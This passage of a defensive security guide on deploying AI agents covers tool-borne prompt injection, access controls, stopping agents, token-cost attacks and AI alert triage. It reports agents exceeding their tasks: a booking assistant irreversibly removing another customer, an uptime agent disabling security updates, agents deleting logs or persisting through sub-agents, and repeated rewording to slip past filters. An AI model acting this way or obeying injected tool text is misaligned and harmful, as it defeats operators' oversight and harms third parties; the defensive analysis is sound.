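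Whatever an agent's tool returns goes into the model's input, so a malicious tool can give the agent instructions. Attackers publish tools under names that resemble legitimate ones, and the agencies warn that agents tend to pick tools with persuasive descriptions. Plug-ins can also steal directly from the people who install them. Thoughtworks' *Token bleed* describes a campaign, uncovered by Aikido Security, in which plug-ins for JetBrains programming tools stole developers' keys to AI services.

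Staff can leak data without any attacker being involved. An accountant who wants a better summary may paste the board papers into an outside chatbot. Some employers encouraged this by measuring AI adoption in tokens used, a practice nicknamed "tokenmaxxing". In ITPro's *Tokenmaxxing crackdowns and AI cybersecurity risks*, a consultant at UBDS Digital says staff feed cloud models material including customer records, financial records and proprietary code in this way, and warns that strict spending limits can push people towards tools the company hasn't approved.

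Those unapproved tools are hard to detect. If a sales manager connects a personal AI assistant to his work mailbox and then leaves the company, the assistant may keep reading the mail. An April 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance found unknown AI agents in 82% of enterprises.

An agent can also exceed its task without being attacked. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) cites an August ABC News report that an AI assistant changed a gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list. Its user had asked only for a booking, and the agent couldn't undo the removal. The agencies call this specification gaming, achieving the stated goal in a way that defeats its purpose. They give the example of an agent told to maximise uptime that switches off security updates to avoid restarts.

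On 16 October NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA formally named such cases "control incidents", which they define as an agent taking significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's rules or oversight. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the definition excludes actions caused by prompt injection, because the agencies count those as instructed. The distinction matters for AI developers, who need to know whether a model's own behaviour was at fault. A company whose agent has just emailed a price list to a stranger won't know which kind of case it has, and in either case should first cut off the agent's access.

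### What the risk lists cover

Several organisations have catalogued these risks. OWASP publishes one top-ten list for applications built on language models and another for agents. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of the techniques attackers use against AI systems. The table shows the nearest OWASP entry for each risk.

| Risk | OWASP language-model list, 2025 | OWASP agentic list, 2026 |
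|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Prompt Injection | Agent Goal Hijack |
| Excessive permissions | Excessive Agency | Identity and Privilege Abuse |
| Compromised tools and plug-ins | Supply Chain | Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities |
| Data leaking to outside services | Sensitive Information Disclosure | No separate entry |
| Unapproved use by staff | None | None |
| Agent exceeding its task | Excessive Agency | Rogue Agents |

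Neither list has an entry for unapproved use, because both deal with applications that an organisation deliberately builds or runs. ATLAS catalogues attacks, so it doesn't help much with a case like the gym booking. A team that works only from these lists could secure every agent it knows about and miss the sales manager's assistant.

Cisco, which sells network and security products, published a much longer catalogue. *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade et al., 2025) sorts attacks into 19 objectives, 40 techniques and 112 subtechniques. Direct prompt injection, for example, is one of four main techniques for an objective called goal hijacking. The report also compares the existing frameworks on seven dimensions. Cisco's gets a "yes" on all seven, while ATLAS gets a "no" for systems with several agents and tools, and OWASP a "partial". Cisco did the scoring,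 so the table is better evidence of what Cisco set out to cover than of how well the catalogue works. But the Five Eyes agencies agree that ATLAS and the 2025 OWASP list concentrate on language models and may miss some attacks specific to agents.

Most companies need only the two OWASP lists, read through once for each new agent. ATLAS gives analysts a shared vocabulary for recording attacks, and Cisco's greater detail suits a team whose main job is testing AI products. Canadian banks and insurers should also read OSFI's *Generative and Agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a bulletin of sound practices from their regulator.

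### Controls, in order

The first control is a register, which extends the list of AI tools in the company's inventory. Contributors to TECHNATION's *Cyber Intelligence Quarterly Briefing* (2026), from a Canadian technology association, would list every account, key and token that lets software act for the organisation, each with a purpose and a named person. The Five Eyes agencies add that systems should refuse any agent missing from the register, and that someone should regularly compare the register with the agents actually running. The manufacturer's entry might look like this:

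| Field | Order agent |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Turn emailed orders into draft orders |
| Owner | Head of sales operations |
| Model | Provider, exact version, date of the last test |
| Account | Its own, not a salesperson's |
| Can read | The orders mailbox, the product list |
| Can change | Draft orders only |
| Outside text it reads | Every email and attachment |
| Needs a person's approval | New delivery addresses, unusually large orders |
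| Spending limit | £20 a day |
| How to stop it | The duty engineer disables the account, and sales staff type in orders by hand |

Each agent needs its own identity and narrow permissions. If it borrows a salesperson's login, nobody can tell later which of them changed an order, and disabling the agent locks out the salesperson. The agencies recommend credentials that expire when the job ends and a fresh permission check for every request. In one of their scenarios, a customer-support agent checks permissions only at start-up, so an attacker who takes over its scheduling component can keep using the old approvals to reach the agents that handle refunds.

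When several people can give an agent work, the system should check the rights of the person making each request as well as the agent's own. The agencies describe an agent that installs patches and has write access across every device. An insider outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent deletes the logs without the system checking whether the insider has the right to do that. An agent should also be unable to change its own permissions.

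The third control is to separate trusted instructions from outside data. Developers can mark the company's instructions as having priority and label emails as untrusted, but the model still reads both and may follow the wrong one. A stronger design follows the agencies' advice to give agents distinct roles, such as a "Reader" and an "Actuator" (the agent that acts), with strict controls on what passes between them. At the manufacturer, one model would read the email with no tools at all and return only a customer number, a product code and a quantity. An ordinary program would check that these are valid before a second component created the draft order. An attacker could still get a false quantity through, but not a request for the price list, because no field could carry it. The method doesn't suit tasks that produce free text, because a summary of an email can contain the attacker's instruction,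 and an agent that reads the summary may follow it.

A person can't approve everything an agent does. BeyondTrust, which sells identity security, found that coding agents requested about 1.28 million commands in four weeks in response to roughly 132,000 prompts, according to Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟*. At ten seconds each, approving them all would take over 3,500 hours, or about 22 people working full time for those four weeks. People facing that many requests would soon approve them without reading.

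Approval should therefore cover the few actions that are hard or impossible to reverse. The agencies name system resets, outbound network connections and the deletion of critical records, and they want a person to review any request to delete logs before it goes ahead. The company has to decide in advance which actions need approval, because an agent under an attacker's influence could decide that its next step doesn't. The approval screen should show the action itself, such as the file and the address it will go to, because an attacker may also be able to influence a description written by the agent.

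Logging comes fifth, and it should cover every tool call, including those the system refused. A useful record has the time, the agent's identity, the tool, the exact request, the text that prompted the request and the result. The agencies acknowledge that such logs grow large and repetitive, so a company may have to keep the full text briefly and the other fields for longer. The agent must not be able to write to its log storage.

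In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga recommends relying on the logs of the systems an agent acts on and treating the agent's own account as a claim to check. For example, an order database records what changed even if the agent reports something different. These logs are especially useful when the agent runs on a supplier's servers and the supplier holds the detailed record. Mitiga sells investigation services and may benefit from this advice, but checking one record against another is ordinary audit practice.

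The last control is a way to stop the agent. Closing its window may not be enough, because an agent can start sub-agents or leave a scheduled job that restarts it. In their October practices, NIST and its partners ask operators to map and restrict these mechanisms and to build ways to block or terminate an agent quickly. For the manufacturer, stopping the order agent means disabling its account, cancelling its tokens, ending its running tasks and removing its scheduled jobs. The duty engineer should practise this when work is quiet. The company also needs a way to restore what the agent changed, which the gym's customer lacked.

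### How well defences against prompt injection hold

The agencies recommend filters that look for malicious instructions, but say that strong input controls only partially mitigate many common risks. They give no success rates. They also warn that small changes in wording can affect the results of agent security tests, and that the tests may not reflect how people use the agent, so a supplier's score may not carry over to a customer's own system.

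An attacker can get past even an excellent filter by trying repeatedly. If an attacker sends the order agent 100 differently worded malicious emails, and each has an independent 1% chance of getting past the filter, the probability that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. In practice, the attempts won't be fully independent. A filter that recognises the attacker's basic idea may stop all 100, but an attacker who learns from each failure may need far fewer. Since a model can write 100 variations in minutes, a company should assume that one will succeed.

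OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra support the same conclusion, although they covered a different attack, in which people try to persuade a model to give help it is meant to refuse. Astra still complied too often for a company to rely on refusals alone.

Filters and instruction priorities only add friction, in the terms of the earlier dispute over barriers. The firm limits come from outside the model. The manufacturer's order agent can't send the price list if its account can't read it, and can't send anything to a stranger if the mail server accepts only registered customers' addresses. A company can therefore test an agent by assuming that an attacker already controls everything it writes and checking how much harm its permissions allow. The agent is ready for use if the worst result is a wrong draft order that a salesperson will probably notice, but if the worst result is a payment to a criminal,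 a better filter won't make the agent safe.

### Agents "this week", defences in 45 days

The Cloud Security Alliance's April briefing tells companies to require security staff to use agents from the first week, but gives companies 45 days to defend those agents. Starting with security staff is risky because their accounts can often access most of the company's systems and much of what they read comes from attackers. An agent working through an analyst's account could spend over a month reading text from attackers with wide access and few safeguards.

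There are still good reasons to hurry. Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026) reports that by November CISA had responded to numerous American incidents involving agentic offensive frameworks, ready-made tools in which AI agents carry out attacks. The alliance's contributors have since held a private briefing with more than 800 CISOs, some of whose organisations had already fallen victim to these tools. Their latest draft lists approval chains that still need a human signature, and purchasing that takes longer than two to four weeks, among defenders' hardest gaps. Staff who use agents also learn how they fail, which helps when they have to secure other people's agents.

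The Five Eyes agencies advise organisations to deploy agents incrementally, starting with clearly defined low-risk tasks. Taken literally, their limit of "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" would rule out most security work, since logs and vulnerability lists are sensitive. The agencies evidently don't intend this, as four of them also promote AI for finding threats and speeding up response in the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on opportunities for artificial intelligence in cyber defence*. After the Hugging Face intrusion, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) called agents a potential "force multiplier" for defenders and encouraged organisations to keep adopting them, with more autonomy only as confidence grows.

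So the disagreement is mainly about order, and the agencies have the better of it, because the most important safeguards take hours. A team can register an agent, give it a separate account without access to live systems, and set a spending limit on the day it starts. The alliance's deadline can stand if the first week's tasks are harmless ones:

| Stage | What the security team's agents do | What the team needs first |
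|---|---|---|
| First week | Summarise public advisories, draft scripts for a person to check, scan a copy of the code in a sandbox | Register entry, separate account, no access to live systems, spending limit, tested way to stop |
| By day 45 | Read live logs and suggest actions | Tool-call log the agent can't alter, limits on outbound connections, trial injection attempts |
| Later, one action at a time | Take reversible actions alone, such as disconnecting one office laptop | A good record of suggestions, a rehearsed way to undo the action |

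The move to the last stage should depend on evidence, and the agencies want operators to withdraw autonomy as well as extend it. If staff check 100 of the agent's suggestions to disconnect a laptop and find them all right, the agent may still make mistakes. An agent that was wrong 3% of the time would get 100 suggestions in a row right about one time in 20. That error rate is tolerable when a mistake leaves somebody without a laptop for an hour, but not when it stops the packing line.

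This also deals with most of the alliance's complaint about human signatures. Managers can approve a type of reversible action once, in advance, so the agent needn't wait for approval in each case. The agencies require a person's approval for high-impact actions, where an hour's delay may do less harm than a mistake. An attack on the packing line is the hard case because both waiting and stopping the line are expensive, so the plant manager's named deputy has to be reachable at night.

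### Token budgets and "denial-of-wallet" attacks

Most outside AI services charge by the token, so an agent can also do harm by running up a bill or using up the company's allowance. In October 2026 the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security and its partners in Australia, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States published *Managing AI Token Consumption for Operational Resilience*. ExecutiveGov reports that the agencies find token-based pricing hard to forecast and expect demand to rise, particularly because agents reprocess earlier content at each step.

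Token use grows quickly when an agent rereads all its working text at every step. Suppose each step adds 2,000 tokens. After 20 steps the text is 40,000 tokens long, but the agent has processed 2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 20) = 420,000 input tokens. After 40 steps it has processed 1.64 million, nearly four times as many for twice the work. Caching, which lets the model reuse text it has already processed, can reduce the cost, and so can splitting a long job into several short ones.

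The agencies recommend three tiers of service. Cyber defence and incident response come first and get reserved capacity. Compliance, policy analysis and other core business functions form a middle tier that the organisation monitors. Routine productivity tasks, such as drafting emails, come last, and the organisation can slow them down when demand peaks. Reserved capacity costs extra, but the agencies consider continuity worth the expense. The manufacturer could move its order agent into the middle tier and leave meeting summaries in the bottom one.

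Attackers can exploit usage-based services in two ways. In a denial-of-tokens attack, they use up the allowance or trigger the provider's rate limits, often by sending automated prompts to a public chatbot, so that legitimate users can't get through. In a denial-of-wallet attack, they run up the bill, for example with complex queries or loops that make a model process its own output repeatedly.

A spending limit stops an attacker from running up the company's bill, but it can also lock the company out once the limit is reached. Giving each application its own key and limit confines the lockout to the application under attack. If someone floods the manufacturer's website chatbot, the chatbot stops for the day, but the order agent and the security team's tools keep working. With one shared key, the same flood could cut off the security team's tools in the middle of an attack.

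Criminals can also steal a key and run up charges themselves. In October OpenCode, which makes a coding agent, told some users of its hosted service that their keys for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other providers had been exposed. It said 1.4% of users were affected. According to Lebanon24, some users reported unauthorised charges of several hundred dollars to $1,700 in one night. Thoughtworks cites an estimate of about $100,000 a day for a single campaign against a compromised account, so losses probably depend heavily on the limit on the key. Only the provider that issued a key can cancel it, at the account holder's request, so the register should record where each key came from and who can log in to cancel it.

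The agencies advise feeding token counts into the system that collects security logs, since a sudden rise may mean someone is using an agent to extract data. A rise can also come from a forgotten agent, or from an employee who finds a new use for a tool. The register shows who owns the key, which helps an analyst tell these cases apart in minutes.

The consultant quoted by ITPro warns that cutting consumption carelessly may strip security instructions and data-handling rules from prompts. A team should trim old conversation and unneeded documents first, then rerun its injection tests to confirm that the agent still resists them.

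gHale (2026) reports in *How to Manage SI Tokens* that the agencies also want critical infrastructure operators to identify the mission-critical functions that depend on AI and plan for periods when less of it is available. Using more than one provider helps, but the agencies also recommend keeping a manual fallback. The manufacturer's sales staff could enter a morning's orders by hand from the printed product list every three months, so that they can still do it when the order agent is off.

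## Monitoring, detecting and responding

An intruder usually leaves traces, such as a login from a new country or a connection from a server to an unfamiliar address. A SIEM (security information and event management system) collects the company's logs in one place and raises an alert when an event matches a detection rule. Most alerts are false alarms, because a rule broad enough to catch intruders also matches a lot of ordinary work.

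### How a SOC handles an alert

First-line analysts read each alert and either close it or pass it to more experienced colleagues. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes this work at a large university's SOC, where two of the researchers worked as analysts during a 14-month study. For a typical alert, an analyst checked the reputation of an outside address, searched the SIEM for the internal machine that had contacted it, matched that machine to a device, and looked up the device's owner. Each system had its own login and query language, so analysts spent much of a shift copying values between browser tabs. Deciding whether the alert was a real intrusion took a small fraction of the time.

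Elastic, which sells search and security software, puts a manual investigation at 30 minutes. The average organisation in a Ponemon Institute survey generated 4,330 alerts a day, had seven people to manage them and investigated 37%, according to TechSpective's *Your SOC Is Investigating Less Than Half Its Alerts Every Day* (2026). At 30 minutes each, investigating every alert would take about 270 people working eight hours a day. (Crogl, which sells an AI platform for this work, commissioned the survey.)

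Many intruders also move faster than an analyst can investigate. Breakout time, the interval between an attacker's first access and the move to another machine, averaged 29 minutes for criminal intrusions in 2025 (CrowdStrike, 2026). *AI-fuelled cyber attacks hit in minutes, warns CrowdStrike* (Salivio, 2026) reports a case in which data theft began within four minutes. A 30-minute investigation would end after the average intruder had reached another machine, even if the analyst opened the alert at once, and an alert in a queue may wait for hours.

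Reading the most severe alerts first doesn't solve this. Some criminal groups specialise in breaking in and then hand the access to a second group. The median time to that hand-off fell from more than 8 hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, according to SecurityWeek's *M-Trends 2026* (2026). Mandiant, Google's incident response business, says the two groups now often work together directly, so a minor alert can quickly become a major compromise.

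### A model at the front of the queue

Anthropic advises letting a model investigate alerts before an analyst does. The model needs only tools for running queries, thinking and writing a report. It returns a verdict in a fixed format, and an analyst can then accept, reject or escalate the verdict.

Shapton, Hanify and Pezzino describe a system of this kind in *Scaling Security Alert Triage With Specialized Agents on Databricks*. It handles low-severity alerts, which their team had mostly left unread. Fixed rules first close alerts that match known harmless activity, such as an approved account doing routine work. These rules handle 30% to 95% of alerts, depending on the source, and use no tokens. For each remaining alert, the system collects the past six months of alerts about the same user, and one of 17 specialised agents decides whether to escalate, monitor or close it. Several times an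 agent escalated an alert because it was the third or fourth suspicious sign from one person. The team's first version used a single prompt for everything and escalated half of all alerts.

An attacker who takes over an approved account will also match the fixed rules, so each rule should have an owner and an expiry date.

Information about the organisation seems to matter at least as much as the choice of model. Elastic raised agreement between its agents' and analysts' verdicts from 60% to 92% without switching models. It gave the agents the written instructions for each detection rule, staff data such as who had just joined or was about to leave, and records of how analysts had closed similar cases in the previous 30 days. When agreement was at 60%, analysts had stopped reading the AI summaries. In the university SOC, the assistant marked 15 alerts about one kind of encrypted tunnel as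 uncertain, and analysts closed them as benign because students there routinely set up such tunnels.

Companies disagree about how closely to direct the model. Anthropic gives it tools and a goal and lets it choose how to investigate, which sometimes found context that a fixed procedure would have missed. Databricks found that open-ended instructions produced more false alarms and that step-by-step instructions consistently did better. Neither has published a comparison of the two approaches on the same alerts, so a company should test both on its own alerts.

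### The two-week pilot

Anthropic suggests starting with one detection rule with a high false-alarm rate. For two weeks, the model gives a verdict every time the rule fires, and the team measures how often the model agrees with a human reviewer. If the agreement rate is tolerable, the team moves on to the next rule.

A model's agreement with a reviewer is a poor measure when real attacks are rare. Suppose a rule at the food manufacturer fires 2,000 times in two weeks and 20 of the alerts are real. The table compares three hypothetical models with a reviewer who gets every alert right.

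| Model | Attacks caught, of 20 | False alarms passed on, of 1,980 | Agreement | Recall | Investigation load | Negative predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls everything harmless | 0 | 0 | 99% | 0% | 0% | 99% |
| Seldom escalates | 12 | 20 | 98.6% | 60% | 1.6% | 99.6% |
| Often escalates | 19 | 180 | 91% | 95% | 10% | 99.9% |

Agreement ranks the useless model first and the best one last. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) uses the measures in the last three columns. Recall is the share of real attacks that reach an analyst. Investigation load is the share of all alerts that the model passes on. Negative predictive value is the share of dismissed alerts that are harmless. It is high for all three models, even the useless one, because 99% of the alerts were harmless. The manufacturer should judge a model by the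 number of attacks it missed (20, 8 or 1 here) and then check that staff can handle its investigation load.

As a human baseline, *SIR-Bench* (2026), a test for investigation agents, puts experienced analysts at catching 85–90% of attacks and rejecting 70–80% of false alarms. On these 2,000 alerts, such an analyst would catch 17 or 18 attacks and pass on roughly 400 to 600 false alarms. The analyst's agreement rate would be only 70–80%, far below that of the model that ignores every alert. *SIR-Bench* weights a missed attack more heavily than a false alarm, since a false alarm only wastes time.

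Twenty attacks are also too few to judge a model by. A model that misses one attack in ten would still catch all 20 about 12% of the time. Many noisy rules will also flag no real attack in a fortnight. The team should add attacks by replaying alerts from old incidents and running tests from Atomic Red Team, a free library of small, safe imitations of attackers' techniques. A model that catches 60 out of 60 probably misses fewer than one in twenty attacks of the same kinds.

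These added attacks also save reviewing time. Checking 2,000 alerts at ten minutes each takes 333 hours, which is more than four people working full time for the two weeks. Checking every alert the model escalates and a random 200 of those it closes takes less time, but with the second model in the table, the 200 would include none of the 8 missed attacks about 42% of the time. Reviewers should record their own verdict before they see the model's, or they will tend to agree with it.

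### How AI triage performed in 2026

Tsegai and colleagues replayed a recorded four-day attack and had agents of five common designs investigate 1,247 of the alerts. Every design missed at least 40.4% of the attack alerts. Agents often took an empty search result as a sign that nothing was wrong. When none of their searches returned a record, four of the five designs dismissed at least 88% of the attack alerts. Asking an agent to check its own work made the results worse. One design corrected 25 wrong decisions but changed 132 correct ones to wrong.

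The researchers then split the job among separate agents. One gathers evidence through a helper and proposes a verdict, another challenges it, and a third decides, requiring stronger evidence to close an alert than to escalate it. This version missed 3.1% of the attacks and sent 18.4% of alerts to analysts, compared with 8.5–14% for the earlier designs. The tests mostly used GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025. The result may not hold for a careful intruder, because 220 of the 225 attack alerts came from noisy website scanning.

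Newer models did better on smaller test sets. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught every attack and rejected 46 of 50 false alarms in one set, and caught 4 of 5 attacks and rejected 27 of 30 false alarms in another.

Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, simulated a large company's systems and found that a model removed about 90% of the false alarms it saw but also closed 31–44% of the attacks. Canale then put a fixed policy ahead of the model to send the riskiest alerts straight to analysts. In three simulations, this policy sent analysts 80% of the detected attacks, and the model wrongly closed none of the remaining 25. In three new simulations, the model wrongly closed four attacks. A company can copy this approach by listing the alerts that a model may never close, such as any involving an administrator's account.

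Results from live operations are mostly about speed. Databricks' agents have handled over 18,000 alerts in a median of 10.5 seconds each and escalated 3.2% of them. The escalated alerts were about ten times more likely to be real than alerts rated medium or high. But analysts have so far checked only the escalated alerts, so nobody knows how many attacks were among the other 17,400 or so. Databricks also counts 6,500 analyst hours saved in the first 30 days, though its analysts would probably never have worked most of those hours.

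At Anthropic, the share of false positives among alerts fell from about one in three to 7%, and investigations that took hours now take three to four minutes. The company says accuracy is harder to measure than speed. Elastic's 92% is the rate at which its analysts agree with the AI's verdicts. They can now accept a verdict and close the case with one click, which may raise the rate even if the verdicts don't improve. Salesforce tested its agent on past cases before relying on it and reported about 95% agreement with its analysts, but a model that called every alert harmless would score 99% on the manufacturer's alerts.

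Across 108 live tickets in the university study, analysts reused at least some of the assistant's text in 91% of cases but accepted its verdict in only 67%. They used it much more once it attached screenshots of each lookup, which they could check at a glance. The heaviest users saved an estimated 30–50% of their time. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Beyond the Hype* (2025) reports similar results from a simulated test of one commercial product, in which analysts were 45–61% faster and 22–29% more accurate.

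Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, interviewed 25 SOC practitioners from 17 organisations. As practitioners hand more work to models, they worry less about false alarms and more about missing attacks because they rely on the model too much. Most reject models for core decisions such as incident analysis. Their worry is justified because data from live operations is missing, so a SOC that lets a model close alerts should keep adding test attacks after the pilot ends.

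### Attacks that raise no alert

A model can triage only the alerts that detection rules raise. ATT&CK, another MITRE catalogue, lists the techniques attackers use against ordinary systems, and most detection tools already label their alerts with those techniques. Anthropic advises companies to map which techniques they can detect, starting with credential theft and movement between machines.

The manufacturer can begin with an afternoon of Atomic Red Team tests. Suppose it runs 12. Its logs record nine, its rules raise an alert for five, and an analyst acts on three. It then needs better logging for three techniques, new rules for four, and faster triage for two. Passing a test shows only that the company caught one version of a technique, since attackers can usually carry it out in several ways.

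The global median dwell time, the period between a break-in and its discovery, rose from 11 days to 14 in 2025, according to Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026). It was 122 days for espionage and for cases involving North Korean IT workers. Some of these intruders hide in network-edge devices that don't supply the usual monitoring data. The manufacturer can still monitor what these devices do to other machines, for example by raising an alert if its firewall ever logs in to a server. Anthropic also suggests having a model regularly search the logs for intruders that detection rules missed.

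Anthropic ranks dwell time and coverage above all other measures. A company with two incidents a year can't calculate a meaningful median dwell time, but it can run simulated attacks and measure the time from the start of each attack to the first alert, and from that alert to the first action.

Decoys can shorten dwell time at little expense. A decoy is an account, file or password with no legitimate use, so anyone who touches it is probably an intruder or a curious employee. The manufacturer could create an unused administrator account, remove its rights, and leave its password in an old script. An attacker's model that reads every file on a shared drive may well find the password and try it. Decoy files are less reliable because backup and search programs also open them, so the team has to exclude those programs from the alerts first.

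### Who may act

Anthropic leaves containment, disclosure and customer messages to people and has models collect evidence, take notes and draft the incident report. The Cloud Security Alliance's April briefing calls for playbooks (lists of response steps) that managers approve in advance and software runs at machine speed. Unit 42 calls for detection and response in under ten minutes, using AI-driven platforms of the kind its parent company sells.

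The breakout figures support automation. If an on-call analyst takes ten minutes to wake up and log in and another 20 to read the evidence, the average criminal will already have reached a second machine. In SC Media, Laura Ellis of the security company Arctic Wolf argues that a team should be able to isolate a machine at 2 a.m. without a meeting.

People are better than automated tools at judging what else depends on a system, and nobody can take back a mistaken message to customers. Attackers can also turn automatic responses against the company. For example, if ten failed logins disable an account, an attacker can lock out the whole security team by typing wrong passwords for each member's account.

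Anthropic's position is closer to the alliance's than it first appears, because Anthropic wants emergency decisions, including containment, settled in advance. They still differ on whether software may carry out an approved action before anyone has read the alert. The answer should depend on how much harm a mistake would do. If a wrong action does harm C and waiting for a person during a real attack does harm L, acting at once does less harm on average when the probability that the alert is real exceeds C ÷ (C + L).

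Suppose that wrongly isolating a laptop costs the manufacturer £100 and that waiting when the alert is real costs £20,000. Isolating the laptop at once is worthwhile if the alert has more than about a 0.5% chance of being real. If wrongly stopping the packing line costs £60,000 and waiting costs £200,000, the chance has to exceed about 23%. Of the 199 alerts that the best model in the pilot escalated, 19 were real, or about 10%, so isolating a laptop is worthwhile but stopping the line is not. Without a daily limit on isolations, the 180 false alerts in two weeks would disconnect about 13 laptops a day, and staff would soon demand exemptions.

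| Action | Cost of a mistake | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| End a user's login sessions | The user logs in again | Software |
| Isolate one office laptop | One person loses about an hour | Software for up to five a day, then the duty analyst |
| Disable an administrator's account | May lock out someone fighting the attack | Duty analyst |
| Take the ordering site offline | Lost orders | Duty engineer, for up to four hours |
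| Stop the packing line | Spoiled food, late deliveries | Plant manager or named deputy |
| Tell customers or regulators | Nobody can take it back | Managing director, with legal advice |

The software could also disable any account that sets off a decoy alarm, because such alarms are rarely false. Each automatic action should alert a person, who then confirms or reverses it.

### Five incidents in one week

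Most companies rehearse with a tabletop exercise, in which staff talk through an imaginary incident. Anthropic says these exercises usually involve one critical security flaw, and recommends a scenario with five incidents in the same week instead. It doesn't explain how to run this, but a company can build the exercise from its own threat scenarios.

The manufacturer needs about half a day for the exercise, in which 40 minutes represent one working day. Someone with no role in the response hands out the cards. The people who would actually make the decisions attend, including a contact from the outside IT provider, and deputies stand in for anyone on holiday that week.

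| Day | What arrives | Who has to deal with it |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | A critical flaw in the ordering site's software, with a public exploit | Duty engineer, head of sales operations |
| Tuesday | Someone uses the decoy password from a salesperson's laptop | Duty analyst, duty engineer |
| Wednesday | The packing-line contractor reports a break-in and tells customers to cut its remote access | Plant manager, duty engineer |
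| Thursday | The order agent has sent one customer's prices to another | Head of sales operations, lawyer, duty engineer |
| Friday | An AI developer writes that its test agent entered the order database three months ago | CISO, lawyer, duty engineer |

Earlier incidents stay open as new ones arrive. The organiser should make one incident a false alarm, for example by revealing on Thursday that the contractor's break-in affected a different customer. This tests whether the team can stand down and move people to other work.

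For each incident, a note-taker records when it arrived, when somebody took charge, when the first containment decision came and who made it, what information was missing, and what other work stopped. Anthropic thinks this kind of note-taking may be the most valuable use of models during an incident. Teams can safely test this during the exercise by having a model keep a second log and comparing it with the note-taker's.

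The team will probably run out of staff time before the technology fails. The duty engineer appears in all five rows and, at ten hours per incident, would need 50 hours that week on top of ordinary work. Decisions may also be delayed waiting for one executive, and the IT provider's other customers may all be calling about Monday's flaw. Some actions conflict with each other. For example, if the engineer rebuilds the ordering server on Monday, the logs that the lawyer needs on Friday may be gone. After the exercise, each of these problems should get an owner and a date, like any other entry in the risk register.

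A discussion can't show whether the backups work. Ellis wants companies to prove they can restore their backups within a measured time, so the manufacturer should time a restore of its order database to a spare server on the same day. If the restore takes nine hours, the manufacturer has to be able to take orders by telephone for at least that long.

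## Keeping the plan valid when the models change

Anthropic and OpenAI released more than 20 models between April and November 2026, or about one every ten days. Anthropic has replaced Claude Mythos Preview twice, so a plan written around it in April now refers to an old product. In June the Five Eyes agencies warned that assumptions about cyber risk can go out of date within months, as Muncaster (2026) reported in *Five Eyes Group Issues Urgent Call to Tackle Frontier AI Threats*. Teams can't rewrite their plans every ten days, so they need a way to tell which parts a new model affects.

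### Deleting the model's name

One test is to delete every model's name from a framework and see which recommendations, deadlines and numbers still make sense. The table shows the results for the main documents.

| Document | Still makes sense | Depends on what models can do | Depends on one product or programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud Security Alliance briefing | The questions, risks and actions | The timetable, from "this week" to six months | The label "Mythos-ready" |
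| Anthropic, seven steps | All seven steps | 24 hours to patch exposed systems, ten times as many findings | Nothing important |
| Five Eyes call to action | All five actions | The warning that change will take months | Nothing |
| UK NCSC, patch wave post | The order of patching | The size of the wave | Nothing |
| New Zealand's NCSC, guidance for defenders | All six actions | Little | Nothing |
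| CrowdStrike, five steps | All five steps | Exploitation within minutes | The products that carry out the steps |
| Palo Alto Networks, May announcement | Faster response, oversight of staff's own agents | 25 minutes from break-in to data theft, a six-month window | A 50% gain over earlier models, the Unit 42 service |
| Bitsight, maturity model | The five stages and the checklist | Little | The DVE score |
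| Sia Partners, sprint | The nine areas of work | The 30-day limit | Its audience, companies outside Project Glasswing |

Most of the advice doesn't depend on Mythos Preview. CrowdStrike mentions Mythos in the text that advertises its five steps but not in the steps themselves. Laura Ellis's column in SC Media is about a different model, GPT-6 Astra, but three of her five priorities match actions that the Five Eyes agencies had recommended in June: reducing what outsiders can reach, strengthening sign-in and rehearsing recovery. Only one, putting internet-facing systems and the patching of staff computers first, relies on Astra's own results. Advice this general lasts well, but it doesn't cover what a team should do differently when a stronger model appears.

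Any number in the plan that depends on what models can do is a measurement or a forecast, so it needs a date and the names of the models it describes. In May, Palo Alto Networks put the newest models' gain in coding efficiency at roughly 50% over their predecessors. Those models were GPT-5.5-Cyber, Mythos and Claude Opus 4.7. All three now have successors, so readers need the names to know which models the figure compares.

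Anthropic's 24-hour deadline doesn't refer to a specific model, but it exists because attackers can write exploits quickly. Xiao and colleagues' fastest run took under an hour, so the deadline already reflects what companies can manage more than what attackers need. When models improve again, a company will gain little by cutting the deadline to 20 hours and more by taking another system off the internet.

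Claims about products and access programmes go out of date fastest. Sia Partners wrote for companies outside Project Glasswing, but Anthropic now takes applications from any organisation. PwC built services on Claude Opus 4.7, and Anthropic has since released Opus 4.8, 5 and 5.5. A plan should therefore describe the kind of model required, such as "a model that can read our code and whose provider allows security testing". The product's name should go in the register of AI tools, where its owner will update it.

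### The models that followed

On 9 June, nine weeks after the Mythos Preview announcement, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to everyone and Claude Mythos 5 to its Glasswing partners. Both are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 runs behind classifiers, smaller AI systems that look for dangerous requests. When a classifier flags a cybersecurity request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead. Anthropic reported at launch that more than 95% of sessions had no such switch.

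When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, it also gave ordinary customers the model with safeguards and limited the advanced cybersecurity functions to testers. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says Astra refuses a wider range of requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high risk.

| Model | Released in 2026 | Cyber work for ordinary customers | Cyber work for approved users |
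|---|---|---|---|
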